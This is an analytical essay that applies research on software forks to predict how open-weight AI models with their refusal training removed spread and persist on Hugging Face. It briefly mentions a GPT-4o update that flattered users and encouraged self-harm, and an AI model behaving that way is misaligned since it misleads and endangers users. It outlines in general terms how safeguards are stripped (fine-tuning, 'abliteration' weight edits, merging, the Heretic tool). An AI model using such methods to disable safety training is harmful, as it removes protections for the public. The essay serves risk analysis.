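# What Research on Software Forks Predicts About the Spread of AI Models with Their Safeguards Removed

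## Software forks, open-weight models and the question that links them

A software fork is a copy of a program's source code that other people develop separately from the original project. Open-source licences let anyone fork a program without asking permission. The office suite LibreOffice began as a fork of OpenOffice.org, and the Apache web server began as a fork of a server whose original developers had stopped working on it. Researchers have catalogued forks, asked developers why they made them, and tracked which ones lasted.

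People now copy and alter AI models in much the same way. OpenAI, Meta, Google, Alibaba and others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. The developers train these models to decline harmful requests, but other people remove the refusals and publish the result, usually labelled "uncensored". A model altered and republished in this way is a stripped model. Hugging Face, the largest website that hosts models for download, had more than 6,500 stripped models in July 2026, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). It is an open question how much of the research on forks applies to stripped models.

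### Weights, refusals and why a release is final

A language model consists mostly of its weights, a long list of numbers that together determine its output for a given input. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by NPR's Huo Jingnan, compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two open-weight models has 116.8 billion parameters in a 60.8 GiB file and took 2.1 million processor-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. Anyone who downloads the file gets the result of that computing for the cost of the disk space, which is a strong reason to start from an existing model instead of training a new one.

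Training has two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text, which for the gpt-oss models meant trillions of tokens. During post-training, the developer shapes how the model responds. In this phase, OpenAI taught the gpt-oss models to refuse requests for illicit advice, among other things, even when a user words the request to get around the training. The refusals come from the same weights as the rest of the model's behavior.

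A company that runs a model on its own servers can add protections such as input and output filters, customer identity checks, and monitoring for misuse. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone who runs an open-weight model can trivially switch such filters off. A downloaded model keeps only the safeguards built into its weights, which come from refusal training and from what the developer left out of the training data.

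The developer also cannot repair a mistake in copies that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. When OpenAI released that model, it acknowledged that attackers could fine-tune it to get past its refusals and that the company would be unable to add mitigations or revoke access. A developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Some users count on this. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, quotes the view that "enforcement becomes pointless" once weights are out.

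People often call such models "open source", and members of that forum disagree about whether the term fits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* prefers "open-weight" for most of them. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with restrictive licence conditions and without the training code. So someone who alters a model may lack the clear legal right and the human-readable source material that someone who forks a program has. The legal difference may matter less than it seems. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) compared 1.86 million models on Hugging Face with their parents, the models they were copied from. They found that licences drifted from restrictive towards permissive terms, sometimes departing from the parent's terms.

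### How people make derivatives

A derivative is any model made from another model's weights, and its base model is the released model it starts from. There are broadly four ways to make a derivative.

Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. It can add a language or writing style, and it can also make the model refuse fewer requests. A lighter variant leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, that loads on top of them.

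Direct weight editing changes the numbers without any further training. When the purpose is to remove refusals, practitioners call it abliteration.

Merging blends the weights of two or more models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of Hugging Face and GitHub from January 2024 to early March 2026, describes people merging models stripped of their safeguards with others to improve abilities such as reasoning.

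Compression, or quantization, stores a model's weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. OpenAI itself compressed gpt-oss, storing most of the weights at 4.25 bits each. At 16 bits each, a common precision, the larger gpt-oss model would fill about 218 GiB instead of 60.8 GiB. Compression is meant to leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

Hugging Face sorts derivatives under four labels that nearly match this list: finetune, adapter, merge and quantized. It has no label for direct editing, and none of the four shows whether anyone removed the refusals, so researchers have to find stripped models by their names, tags and descriptions. The record of which model came from which also depends largely on what uploaders declare. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on the site name their parent. GitHub, the main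 site for open-source code, records the parent automatically when someone uses its fork function, so the record is more complete for programs than for models.

### What counts as a fork

*A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks* (Robles and González-Barahona, 2012) gives the strictest definition in use. A fork must have a new project name, a branch of the original's code, a parallel infrastructure (website, version control, mailing lists), and a new developer community separate from the old one. The study excludes Wireshark because the developers of Ethereal had only renamed their own program after trademark trouble, and Gereqi because it contained no code from Amarok, the program it had supposedly forked. It also distinguishes forks from derivations, which build on an existing system but stay compatible with it, and from mods, which run only if the user has the original.

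GitHub broadened the meaning of "fork". *Forking Without Clicking* (2020) describes a shift from forks as splits to be avoided to forking as the technical act of duplicating a repository. In *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020) therefore separate hard forks, which people develop independently of the original, from social forks, public copies that people often make to propose a change to the original or to keep as a bookmark. The difference is mainly one of intention, which can change. More than half of the 18 maintainers they interviewed had begun with a social fork and later developed it independently, often after the original project ignored or rejected their changes. Only about 36% of the hard forks they detected had a new name, so Robles and González-Barahona's first criterion, taken literally, would exclude most of them.

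Three cases show how the definitions fare with models.

| Case | New name | Copied material | Own infrastructure | Own community | Fork? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped model under a new name | Yes | Yes | Its own page on a shared hub | Often one person | Yes, a hard fork |
| Compressed copy of that model | Usually the old name plus a format | Yes, converted | A page under another account | None that develops it | No, a copy of a fork |
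| Unpublished private edit | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The first case is less clear than it looks in the table. In 10a Labs' survey, 61% of producers, the people who remove refusals, had published only one stripped model. One person is certainly separate from OpenAI's staff, but one person with one upload is hardly a community or a line of development. The result could also be called a derivation, since it generally runs in the same software as its base model. (An adapter is closer still to a mod, because it needs the base model to run.) The producer's intention makes it a fork, because the producer has reversed a choice that the original developer made on purpose and does not expect the developer to adopt the change. The label fits best where a producer maintains a series, as with the Dolphin models, whose maker has published 1,566 repositories and has taken a commission from a company,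 Venice.ai.

The compressed copy fails for a simpler reason. Its maker is a redistributor, someone who converts a stripped model to another format and republishes it without doing any of the stripping. Zhou and colleagues likewise discarded GitHub copies to which nobody had made changes after the copying. The decision has large consequences for any count: 10a Labs found 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 compressed copies, so treating the copies as forks would more than triple the total. (Both figures count repositories, which a language model sorted in a single pass without a human check.)

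Social forks are public, so a private edit does not count even as a social fork. Firms also run privately patched software in-house, and studies of public repositories miss those versions too. The omission matters more for models, because someone who wants a model without refusals for personal use does not need to publish the edited file for it to work.

### Four meanings of "spread"

People who say that stripped models are spreading may mean that producers are publishing more variants, that more copies are available, that downloads are rising, or that more people are using them. Each has its own measure, and each measure is worse than the one before it.

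Variants and copies can at least be counted, but downloads are harder to interpret. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files, including requests that fetch only a file's header information. For GGUF, a format common among compressed models, it counts every file, so a person who copies a whole repository can register several downloads. The site does not deduplicate the figures by user. In a thread on its forum, *Model download statistics*, a researcher asks why the totals for some models fell from one day to another, and the reply is that the default figure covers only the last 30 days.

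It is very hard to observe how people use these models. The models run on people's own computers and need no internet connection, so, as WYSU notes, developers cannot see what anyone asks them. Researchers rely instead on indirect evidence, such as public applications built with a model whose safeguards have been removed.

Suppose a producer publishes one model with its safeguards removed, and ten redistributors each convert it. There are now eleven copies but still only one variant. If a company's test server then downloads one of the files every night, downloads rise by about thirty a month without any new users. If someone passes the file to twenty friends on a memory stick, use rises without adding to the download count.

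Real data also show applications and variants growing at different times. 10a Labs found that people were creating about 30 applications a month on GitHub around stripped models in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025, with the acceleration starting in mid-2025. New variants surged later. Producers had averaged about 89 original models a month over 22 months, then averaged about 338 after November 2025, when a tool called Heretic automated the work. 10a Labs links the earlier rise in applications to Ollama, a service that lets people install a model with one command. Anyone who counted only variants would have dated the growth several months late. The number of applications is also a rough measure of use, since a GitHub repository may have no users.

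In their 2012 study, Robles and González-Barahona marked a project as discontinued if they found no activity in it since mid-2010, roughly a year before they looked. Zhou and colleagues also went by activity, using the record of changes to the code. Both studies measure survival, meaning that somebody is still developing the fork. For models, the nearest equivalent is a producer who keeps publishing. Persistence means that a copy is still available, whether or not anyone maintains it. Software can persist without surviving, since an abandoned program may stay on a server for years, but the difference is greater for models. A producer who uploads one stripped model and never returns would count as discontinued under the 2012 test within about a year, while the model still gives the same kind of answers as on its first day. Redistributors increase the difference, because their copies are under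 other accounts and on other sites and remain available if the original disappears.

### The argument under test

Applying fork research to AI models stripped of their safeguards relies on an analogy. Developers fork software for a handful of recurring reasons, and few of the many forks become lasting projects. Stripped models resemble forks in that anyone can make one without the original developer's cooperation, the maker departs from one of that developer's decisions, and the result appears in public beside the original. Some of the patterns found in forks should therefore hold for stripped models too.

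Which findings about software forks apply to AI models depends on what causes them. The analogy looks sound for the reasons people fork. Forks arise from disagreements between a project and its users, and a model's refusals produce the same kind of disagreement. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told NPR that he objects to a "very small set of entities" deciding what is acceptable, and many people who forked a program have complained about its leadership in similar terms.

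The comparison between forks and models is weaker on survival. Robles and González-Barahona cite the software writer David A. Wheeler, who thought most forks would die because declaring a fork is easy but continuing one takes considerable effort. His reasoning assumes that programs need upkeep, since an unmaintained program accumulates unrepaired faults, stops working with newer software and falls behind the original. If models with their safeguards removed need no comparable upkeep, the main reason to expect them to fade does not apply.

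This premise is the most open to doubt in the argument. Weights do not decay, and a stripped model needs little more than a program that can still load it. But developers keep releasing better base models, so a stripped version of last year's model loses its appeal, and a producer who wants to keep up has to repeat the work for each new release. That would be a kind of upkeep for the producer, though the old files would not need it. In that case, fork research could be a fair guide to which producers stay active but a poor guide to how long their models remain available.

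## Catalogues of well-known forks: why they began and how they ended

When Robles and González-Barahona started their catalogue in August 2011, they knew of no earlier attempt to study forks as a whole. Programmers had strong, mostly disapproving opinions about forking and argued over a handful of famous splits. A Google search for "software fork" gave about 45 million results, too many to sort, so they turned to the English Wikipedia. It listed around 30 forks, and a search there for the same words returned 1,500 pages. They went through those pages by hand and found 235 candidates, then removed 15 that were clones, branches or derivations, which left 220 forks.

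For each fork, Robles and González-Barahona looked up when it began, why it began, and whether it and the original were still active. They usually found the reason on the fork's own website. They got through five to eight forks an hour, which is little time to judge why a group of people split up. They also published their notes on every fork, so other researchers can check their classifications.

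### Why developers forked

| Main reason | Forks | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical (a function the leaders would not add) | 60 | 27.3% | Poppler, from xpdf |
| Original project discontinued | 44 | 20.0% | Apache, from NCSA HTTPd |
| More community-driven development | 29 | 13.2% | LibreOffice, from OpenOffice.org |
| Legal issues | 24 | 10.9% | X.Org, from XFree86 |
| Commercial strategy | 20 | 9.1% | WebKit, from KHTML |
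| Differences among the developers | 16 | 7.3% | OpenBSD, from NetBSD |
| Experimental | 5 | 2.3% | |
| No reason found | 22 | 10.0% | |

The researchers had trouble separating technical forks from forks over community involvement or differences among developers, because many forks had two or all three of these motives. The table lists Carrier, a fork of the instant-messaging program Pidgin, as a technical fork. Pidgin's developers had refused to let users resize the box they type in, but a closer look showed that the disagreement went beyond this small feature. According to the Coding Horror blog post *oh yeah fork you*, which uses the fork's earlier name, Funpidgin, the fork's developers intended to replace Pidgin altogether.

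It is probably safer to add the three categories together, because the split between them depends heavily on what the forkers chose to write about themselves, and a rejected feature makes a better public explanation than a personal conflict. Together they cover 105 of the 220 forks, or 48%, and in each of these forks some people wanted a change that the project's leaders would not make. Nyman and Lindman (2013), who define forks more broadly to include any separate project built on existing code, also find that the most common reason for forking is to fit a program to a specific need.

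Some programs had attracted several forks, including the database MySQL, the game Tux Racer and the file-sharing client DC++. Robles and González-Barahona concluded that once somebody has forked a project, people can fork it again for more minor reasons. This was their impression from reading the cases, and they did not measure it. It is plausible, because the first forkers have already broken the taboo and shown that the code can be built and run outside the original project.

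Only 13 of the forks they could date began before 1998, while about 20 a year began from 2003 onwards. The number of open-source projects grew exponentially over the same period, and the number of forks did not keep pace.

### How the forks ended

Wheeler listed four possible endings: the fork dies, the fork merges back, the original dies, or both carry on. Robles and González-Barahona added a fifth, in which both die. The middle column below gives their results. The right-hand column leaves out the 44 forks that took over a project because its developers had stopped working on it or seemed about to stop.

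| Outcome | All forks | Without the 44 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 95 (43.6%) | 95 (54.6%) |
| Original discontinued, fork continues | 65 (29.8%) | 21 (12.1%) |
| Fork discontinued, original continues | 30 (13.8%) | 30 (17.2%) |
| Both discontinued | 19 (8.7%) | 19 (10.9%) |
| Fork merged back | 7 (3.2%) | 7 (4.0%) |
| Other | 2 (0.9%) | 2 (1.1%) |
| Total | 218 | 174 |

(The outcomes add up to 218 forks. The study does not account for the other two.)

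Wheeler conjectured that most forks die. Robles and González-Barahona replied that more than twice as many originals as forks had died, but conceded that the comparison is unfair because some forks continued abandoned projects. Apache, for example, did not defeat the NCSA server, whose developers had already left. Without such continuation forks, the count was 30 dead forks and 21 dead originals, a difference the researchers thought too small to support Wheeler's conjecture. Their explanation was that developers know the difficulties of forking, including a new name and competition with an established project, and go ahead only when they have a good chance of success.

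Comparing forks with their originals is a slightly odd way to test Wheeler's claim, though. If the question is whether most forks die, the relevant measure is the share still alive. Of the 174 forks that did not continue an abandoned project, 116 (two thirds) were still active. By that measure, the catalogue contradicts Wheeler's claim even after the correction.

The figure of 44 is also somewhat doubtful. It matches the number in the table of reasons, which would mean that every fork that took over an abandoned project was still alive in 2011. Robles and González-Barahona may have copied it from that table. If some of those forks had died, they belong under "both discontinued". More than 21 of the other forks would then have outlived their originals, and the gap between 21 and 30 would narrow.

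Zhou and colleagues' 2020 summary of the study swaps two figures from the published table, giving 29.8% for discontinued forks and 13.8% for discontinued originals. Readers who know the study only through later papers may therefore have them backwards. The error makes the catalogue seem to support Wheeler much more than it does, but it doesn't affect Zhou and colleagues' own GitHub data.

"Both continue" is a generous label too. A project counted as continuing if it had one release or code change since mid-2010, which a single maintainer could manage. A fork begun after that date therefore counted even if its developers soon abandoned it. At about 20 new forks a year, this would apply to perhaps 20 of the 220. Zhou and colleagues wrote that there are few well-known cases in which both communities survived a hard fork in good health, and they gave the BSD family of operating systems as the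 prominent exception.

Forks rarely merged back, and those that did seldom combined their code with the original's. When EGCS, a fork of the GNU compiler GCC, proved technically better, the GNU project adopted it and dropped its own version. The Linux developers gave up their fork of the GNU C library once the original had improved, but they could not contribute their changes because nobody was sure who had written them.

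### Which forks get into a catalogue

The researchers treated a fork as significant if the English Wikipedia mentioned it. They tested this against the top 300 Google results for "software fork" and found no forks they had missed. But Google also favours forks that people have written about, so the check could not reveal ones that nobody had noticed. Zhou and colleagues similarly point out that the sample leans towards projects that had already achieved some success.

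Sampling forks from Wikipedia can greatly inflate their apparent survival rate. Suppose developers start 1,000 forks, of which 900 die within a year and 100 last. Wikipedia mentions 2% of the failures, because a few caused memorable rows, and 60% of the forks that last. A researcher working from Wikipedia would then find 18 dead forks and 60 live ones, and would report a survival rate of 77% when the true rate was 10%. In the real catalogue, 73% of forks are still active, including continuation forks. Nobody knows the true rate for that period, but Wheeler could have been right about forks in general even if Robles and González-Barahona were right about well-known ones.

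The same doubt applies to their claim that forking makes software more sustainable. They based it on how rarely both projects died compared with the usual rate of abandonment in open source, but programs famous enough to have famous forks are not typical. Relying on Wikipedia may also explain why the number of forks per year stayed flat while the number of projects grew, since its editors may not have added obscure forks as fast as developers made them. Studies that search GitHub directly avoid much of this problem.

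### One fork over unmet requirements

*Code forking in open-source software* (Ernst, Easterbrook and Mylopoulos, 2010) examines a single fork in more detail than a survey that covers eight forks an hour, which cannot show whether a fork gave its makers what they wanted. In January 2005 two University of Toronto faculty members forked Trac, a tool programmers use to track bugs and share documents, and turned it into DrProject, a version for undergraduate courses. They wanted it to handle many student projects at once, and to have a simpler interface and code that students could maintain. Trac's developers could not commit to supporting multiple projects, and the university had already tried several times to develop its own tool, with little success.

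Ernst and colleagues surveyed three of Trac's senior developers and interviewed both leaders of the fork. From this they theorised that people fork a program when they need something it does not do and cannot get it within the existing project. They then checked whether the fork had achieved its aims. DrProject averaged 44.5 on a standard measure of how tangled a program's code is, about a fifth lower than Trac's 56.3, even though it did more. It had explanatory comments for 46% of its functions, compared with 22% in Trac. Tests with students gave weaker evidence that the interface had become easier to use.

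The fork had advantages that others might lack: Trac's code was well structured, the two tools needed mostly the same core functions, and one of Trac's own architects helped with the move. Ernst and colleagues think his involvement helps explain why the split caused no bad feeling. The leaders of DrProject still saw two serious drawbacks. They had lost Trac's community, whose members found and fixed bugs, and they might struggle to build another. They also expected difficulty adding Trac's later fixes and security patches, because the two programs were becoming less alike. One of the leaders doubted that undergraduates could replace Trac's community, since he took a mark of 80% on an assignment to mean that a fifth of the code was buggy.

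This is one fork, and the researchers examined it about a year after it began, so it is little evidence of whether forks survive. It does illustrate Wheeler's argument about effort. Making DrProject took about four months of development, and the lasting disadvantage was losing the help of everyone who had stayed with Trac.

### Forks after a licence change

*The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) examines three forks with much more money behind them. Each began when a program's owner replaced its open-source licence with a more restrictive one, largely to stop cloud companies from profiting from the software without contributing enough in return. Elastic changed the licence of its search engine Elasticsearch in 2021, and Amazon forked it as OpenSearch. HashiCorp did the same with the infrastructure tool Terraform in 2023, and Redis with the database of the same name in 2024. Groups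 of companies forked these as OpenTofu and Valkey under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. All three forks kept the old licences.

Foster counted the people who made regular changes to each program and worked out who employed them from their profiles, email addresses and LinkedIn pages. "Regular" meant at least ten changes a year for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, and at least five in the period studied for the other programs. The first-year figures for Valkey come from a later talk, *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026).

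| Original and fork | Outsiders among the original's regular contributors, year before the change | Same, after the change | Regular contributors to the fork in its first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, OpenSearch | 3 of 70 | 2 of 67 | 9, of whom 7 worked for Amazon |
| Terraform, OpenTofu | 2 of 23 | 2 of 26 | 31 at 11 organisations, none from Terraform |
| Redis, Valkey | 12 of 18 | 0 of 7 (six months) | 52 at 13 companies, 22 of them from Redis |

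Elastic and HashiCorp lost almost no contributors, because almost nobody outside the companies had been writing the code. Their users rebelled instead. Redis had depended on people at Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson, and all of its regular outside contributors stopped work on it within six months. Most moved to Valkey, which launched eight days after Redis changed its licence.

OpenTofu is the most surprising of the three because none of its regular contributors had worked on Terraform, yet they kept it going through its first year. Older forks that did well, such as LibreOffice and MariaDB, were generally led by people from the original project. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals had backed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse its decision, but only 31 people made regular changes to the fork, and employees of one company, Spacelift, wrote 55% of the added lines.

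Employers therefore paid for most of the work on these forks. At OpenSearch, a handful of Amazon staff wrote 80% of the new lines in the first year. By the year before Amazon handed the project to the Linux Foundation in September 2024, the share written by regular Amazon contributors had fallen to 63%. Work on Valkey was spread more widely from the start. *Forking Ahead*, an anniversary article by the Linux Foundation, which hosts Valkey, counts nearly 50 contributing companies after a year. Foster counts only 13, presumably because the Linux Foundation's figure includes firms that made only a few changes.

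Foster thought in 2024 that it was too early to call any of the forks a success. By 2026 she could report that people were using both the originals and the forks, and that some users had switched, especially to OpenTofu and Valkey. Her evidence was GitHub activity, such as the number of people who star a project, which is only a rough guide to use. Elastic and Redis had meanwhile added back an open-source licence alongside the restrictive ones.

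She chose these cases because they had produced lasting forks. Companies had moved about 18 projects to licences that were not open source since 2018, and she found only five sustained forks among them. All five followed decisions by the same three companies, and the two besides these cases were forks of Kibana and Vault. MongoDB, whose licence change in 2018 began the trend, never had a sustained fork. Even a restriction that annoys many users often fails to produce one.

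### What the catalogues predict for stripped models

If stripped models behave like the forks in these catalogues, they should appear where users want something that a developer has firmly declined to provide. That pattern was the most common in the 2012 study and is central to Ernst and colleagues' theory, and refusal training fits it well. The classification has no category for removing a restriction, so a stripped model would probably count as technical, much as Carrier did, with an underlying argument about who gets to decide. Foster's 18 relicensed projects suggest that some base models would never get a maintained stripped version.

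The first stripped version of a base model should make later ones easier to justify. People would then publish more versions of the same model for slighter reasons, such as a small difference in tone or a preference for their own method. If stripped models follow the pattern of software forks, whose count was flat after 2003, the number of notable stripped models would grow more slowly than the number of base models.

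The right-hand column of the outcomes table is the better guide to survival, because most of the companies that release base models are still in business. It implies that about two thirds of producers would still be at work some years later, usually alongside the original developer, and that about 4% of stripped models would end with the developer taking the change back into its own model. The two-thirds figure is hard to believe for producers in general, because it comes from forks prominent enough for Wikipedia. It can fairly be applied to a known series such as Dolphin, but it offers little guidance on somebody who uploads one model and moves on.

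Foster's cases suggest that people who strip safeguards from models need no connection with the original developer, since OpenTofu's contributors had none with Terraform, but that they do need someone to pay for the work. If so, stripped models backed by a company would probably keep up with new base models, while most hobbyists working alone would drop out.

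## Mining GitHub: how rare lasting forks are

A search of GitHub finds far more failed forks than a search of Wikipedia, because GitHub lists every copy that someone makes with its fork function. Zhou and colleagues used data from June 2019, when GitHub had over 125 million repositories (the folders in which projects keep their code and its history). GitHub listed 47 million of these repositories as forks.

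### Finding hard forks among 47 million copies

GitHub does not mark which forks are hard forks, and 47 million are too many to read. Zhou and colleagues therefore wrote a program to classify them in two steps. It began by picking out every fork that met at least one of five conditions:

- The fork's owner had described it as a "fork of" something.
- Other people had sent it at least three pull requests (proposals to add a change).
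- It had at least 100 commits (recorded changes) of its own.
- More than a year had passed between its first and last commits.
- Its name differed from the original's by at least three characters.

That produced 63,314 candidates. The program then discarded coursework, collections of documents, forks with no commits of their own, and forks with fewer than three stars, which GitHub users give to projects that interest them. It also discarded forks that had merged 30% or more of their commits into the original, because their owners were evidently still contributing to it. After a few more similar checks, 15,306 hard forks remained.

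The researchers checked a random 300 of these by hand and judged 14 to be mistakes, so they estimated the program's precision at about 95%. They could not tell how many hard forks it had missed. They knew of only three hard forks with both the fork and the original on GitHub, and the program had found all three.

Hard forks were thus about 0.03% of all forks, or one in 3,000. This is a poor measure of how hard it is to start a separate project, because most people who press the fork button are not trying to start one. The vast majority of the 47 million forks had no stars and no activity after they were created. Only 0.2%, or roughly 94,000, had three or more stars, and about a sixth of those were hard forks. In *Exploring Trends and Practices of Forks in Open-Source Software Repositories*, Hadian, Ghari and colleagues (2022) took the Java projects among Zhou and colleagues' hard forks and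 gathered every related repository. Of these 367,353 repositories, 289,501 (79%) contained no changes.

The boundary between hard and social forks is also somewhat arbitrary. Hadian and colleagues point out that nobody had rigorously justified the 30% limit, and they tried other limits on 2,567 Java forks. The number of hard forks ranged from 919, when a single commit sent back to the original was enough to make a fork social, to 1,634, when the owner had to send back every commit. A difference of that size would not change the conclusion that hard forks are rare.

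GitHub's fork labels are another source of error, because GitHub doesn't label copies made by hand or from another site. *Forking Without Clicking* compared the labels with the code itself in 41.4 million repositories and found that between 1.6 million and 6.8 million forks may be unlabeled. Zhou and colleagues' count is therefore probably too low, though by how much is unclear.

A newer count applies stricter tests to more popular projects. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected the 5.8 million forks of 2,000 of the most-starred software projects on GitHub. They kept forks with at least ten stars, at least 100 commits of their own and some activity in the past year. Only 3,820 passed, about 0.07% (the paper prints 0.08%). Roughly half of the 2,000 projects had no such fork. Among the projects that had any, the fifth with the most accounted for 63% of the total.

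Hadian and colleagues' figures are also consistent with Robles and González-Barahona's impression that one fork makes the next one easier. Hadian's team traced 15,248 of the hard forks to 12,985 originals, so projects with at least one hard fork had an average of 0.17 additional ones. Projects with any kind of fork had an average of about 0.003 hard forks. But popular projects attract more forks of every kind, so the first fork need not have encouraged the others.

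### What became of the 15,306

To see how the forks had fared, Zhou and colleagues plotted the commits to each fork and its original in three-month intervals. They printed the graphs on cards, 100 at a time, sorted similar ones into piles, and wrote a program to recognise the patterns in the rest.

| Original when forked | What happened | Hard forks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Fork outlived the original | 7,280 | 47.6% |
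| Active | Fork stopped before the original | 6,251 | 40.8% |
| Active | Both stayed active | 723 | 4.7% |
| Inactive | Fork stayed active for more than two quarters | 632 | 4.1% |
| Inactive | Fork stopped within two quarters | 420 | 2.7% |

The study reports these results in three groups. In 47.6% of cases, the fork outlived an original that was active at the time of the fork. In 43.6%, a figure that combines two rows of the table, the fork stopped. In the remaining 8.8%, the fork stayed active alongside the original or revived a dead project. The table gives 1,355 forks for this last group, but the text gives 1,157. The percentage matches 1,355, so 1,157 is presumably an error.

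The text also describes the 8.8% as cases in which both projects remained active, but this is wrong for the 576 revivals in which the original never resumed. Both projects were active in only 779 cases (5.1%), which are the 723 in the table and 56 revivals in which the original also resumed.

The largest group, at 47.6%, consists of forks that stayed active after activity on the original had ended. Some of them may have stopped later, so the figure is not the share of forks still active in 2019.

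### Why these shares are not the odds for a new fork

The 47.6% figure is not a new fork's chance of outliving the original program, because most forks that failed quickly were missing from the table. Of the 15,306 hard forks, 11,268 (74%) met the condition of having commits more than a year apart, which a fork abandoned after a month could not meet. Such a fork could still qualify another way, such as by having a new name, but it also needed three stars and at least one commit of its own.

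Another problem is that the data end in June 2019, so Zhou and colleagues could tell which forks had stopped by then but not how long the active ones would continue. Statisticians call these unfinished lifespans right-censored.

A researcher might want to estimate the chance that a fork lasts more than three years, using data on four forks that ends today. Fork A stopped after one year and fork B after three. Fork C is two years old, fork D is four, and both are still active. Counting C as a success gives two out of four, but C has not reached three years yet. Leaving C out gives one out of three, but ignores that C lasted through its first two years.

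The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each fork for as long as it was observed. Three of the four forks, or 75%, lasted more than one year. When B stopped at three years, only B and D were still under observation, so half of the remaining forks survived that point. Multiplying 75% by 50% gives an estimate that 37.5% of forks last more than three years.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the censoring and warn that older forks have had more time to stop, but their table pools forks of all ages without adjusting for it.

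Later studies use survival methods, but on ordinary projects. In *Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects*, Robinson, Koulecar and colleagues (2022) found that projects lasted longer if they had large teams, frequent revisions and major releases, or if their developers kept them on several hosting sites. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) applies the Kaplan–Meier estimator to 27 tools, of which 22 had gone inactive and five were still active and therefore censored. Hadian and colleagues set out to study how long hard and social forks survive, but they report the number of commits per day. Estimating the odds that a fork will last would require following a group of forks from the day they were copied, and none of these studies does that.

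Such a study would also have to decide how long a project must be inactive to count as abandoned. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (2025) uses six months without a commit, and the study of robustness tools uses 180 days. Six months may be too short. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) tested several cut-offs on the main developers of popular projects, looking only at gaps that ended with the developer's return. A six-month rule would have wrongly counted 41% of those developers as gone at some point, and a one-year rule 18%. They tested individual developers, and a project with several developers will have shorter gaps, but many forks have only one developer.

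### Why the Wikipedia catalogue looks so different

In the 2012 catalogue, both projects were still going in 43.6% of cases, compared with the 8.8% that Zhou and colleagues report. The share of forks that faded on GitHub is also 43.6%, by coincidence. Regrouping the two sets of results makes them easier to compare.

| Outcome | Wikipedia catalogue, 218 forks | GitHub, 15,306 hard forks |
|---|---|---|
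| Both active | 43.6% | 5.1% |
| Fork outlasted the original | 29.8% | 51.3% |
| Fork stopped, whatever happened to the original | 22.5% | 43.6% |
| Merged back or other | 4.1% | No separate category |

Part of the difference comes from definitions. The 8.8% includes the 576 revivals of projects whose originals stayed dead, so the gap is wider than in the published figures. In the catalogue, a single recent change was also enough for a project to count as continuing, while Zhou and colleagues looked for activity over extended periods. They treated merging back as a form of interaction between a fork and its original, not as an ending.

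Sampling probably matters more. The catalogue favoured well-known originals and forks, and projects like MySQL and GCC have had developers for decades. On GitHub, a fork needed three stars to be counted, and its original could be a project that one person wrote and then abandoned. Of the 14,254 hard forks made from active projects, 7,280 outlived them. The low share of pairs in which both projects survived is therefore due at least as much to originals dying as to forks dying.

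Wheeler's conjecture concerns the share of forks that stopped. That share was 22.5% among the famous forks in the catalogue and roughly double that, 43.6%, among the less famous but still visible forks on GitHub. It would presumably be higher still if researchers could include the forks with no stars whose owners had meant to build something.

### How rejected contributions become forks

Zhou and colleagues' 18 interviews show in more detail how social forks turn into hard ones. One owner, who worked on a reinforcement-learning program, reported problems and sent pull requests but heard back only two months later, when his own version was already attracting interest. Maintainers rejected other owners' changes as outside the project's scope. The owner of a machine-learning fork only wanted to fix an incompatibility with some libraries, but he added functions as he went, and other users found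 his version and moved to it.

The interviews also suggest that the old stigma against forking has mostly gone. When asked about forks, the developers thought of social forks and spoke well of them, and the interviewers had to keep steering them back to hard forks. Some then worried about divided communities or confused users, but these worries were mostly hypothetical. A maintainer of a much-copied microcontroller project thought a fork was good if it served different people, such as beginners. Another said he would help with forks of his own project.

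The 18 participants were not typical developers, however. The researchers invited 242 people who had been active in the past two years, and 7% accepted. People with a thriving fork are likely to think well of forking. Only four participants maintained a project that someone else had forked, so few of those who might have resented forking took part.

A larger survey by Businge, Zerouali and colleagues (2022), in *Variant Forks*, supports the account of how forks begin. They wrote to 762 maintainers of forks that were active at the same time as their originals, and 105 replied. The respondents gave 145 motives between them:

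| Motive | Times given | Most common details |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 84 | Fixing bugs or security holes (19), different goals (17), new features (17) |
| Governance | 34 | Original's maintainers unresponsive (18) or unwilling to accept a feature (15) |
| Other | 24 | Supporting the respondent's own projects (8), helping the original (7) |
| Legal | 3 | Code that was or had to stay closed |

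The categories overlap, much as they did in the catalogue. One respondent, who gave both technical and governance reasons, had submitted a large change in February 2018. The discussion ran to 218 comments, but by October 2021 the maintainer had neither accepted nor rejected the change. In another case, a team forked a project because nobody had responded to the bug fixes it submitted. The maintainer merged the fixes about a month later, and the team closed its fork.

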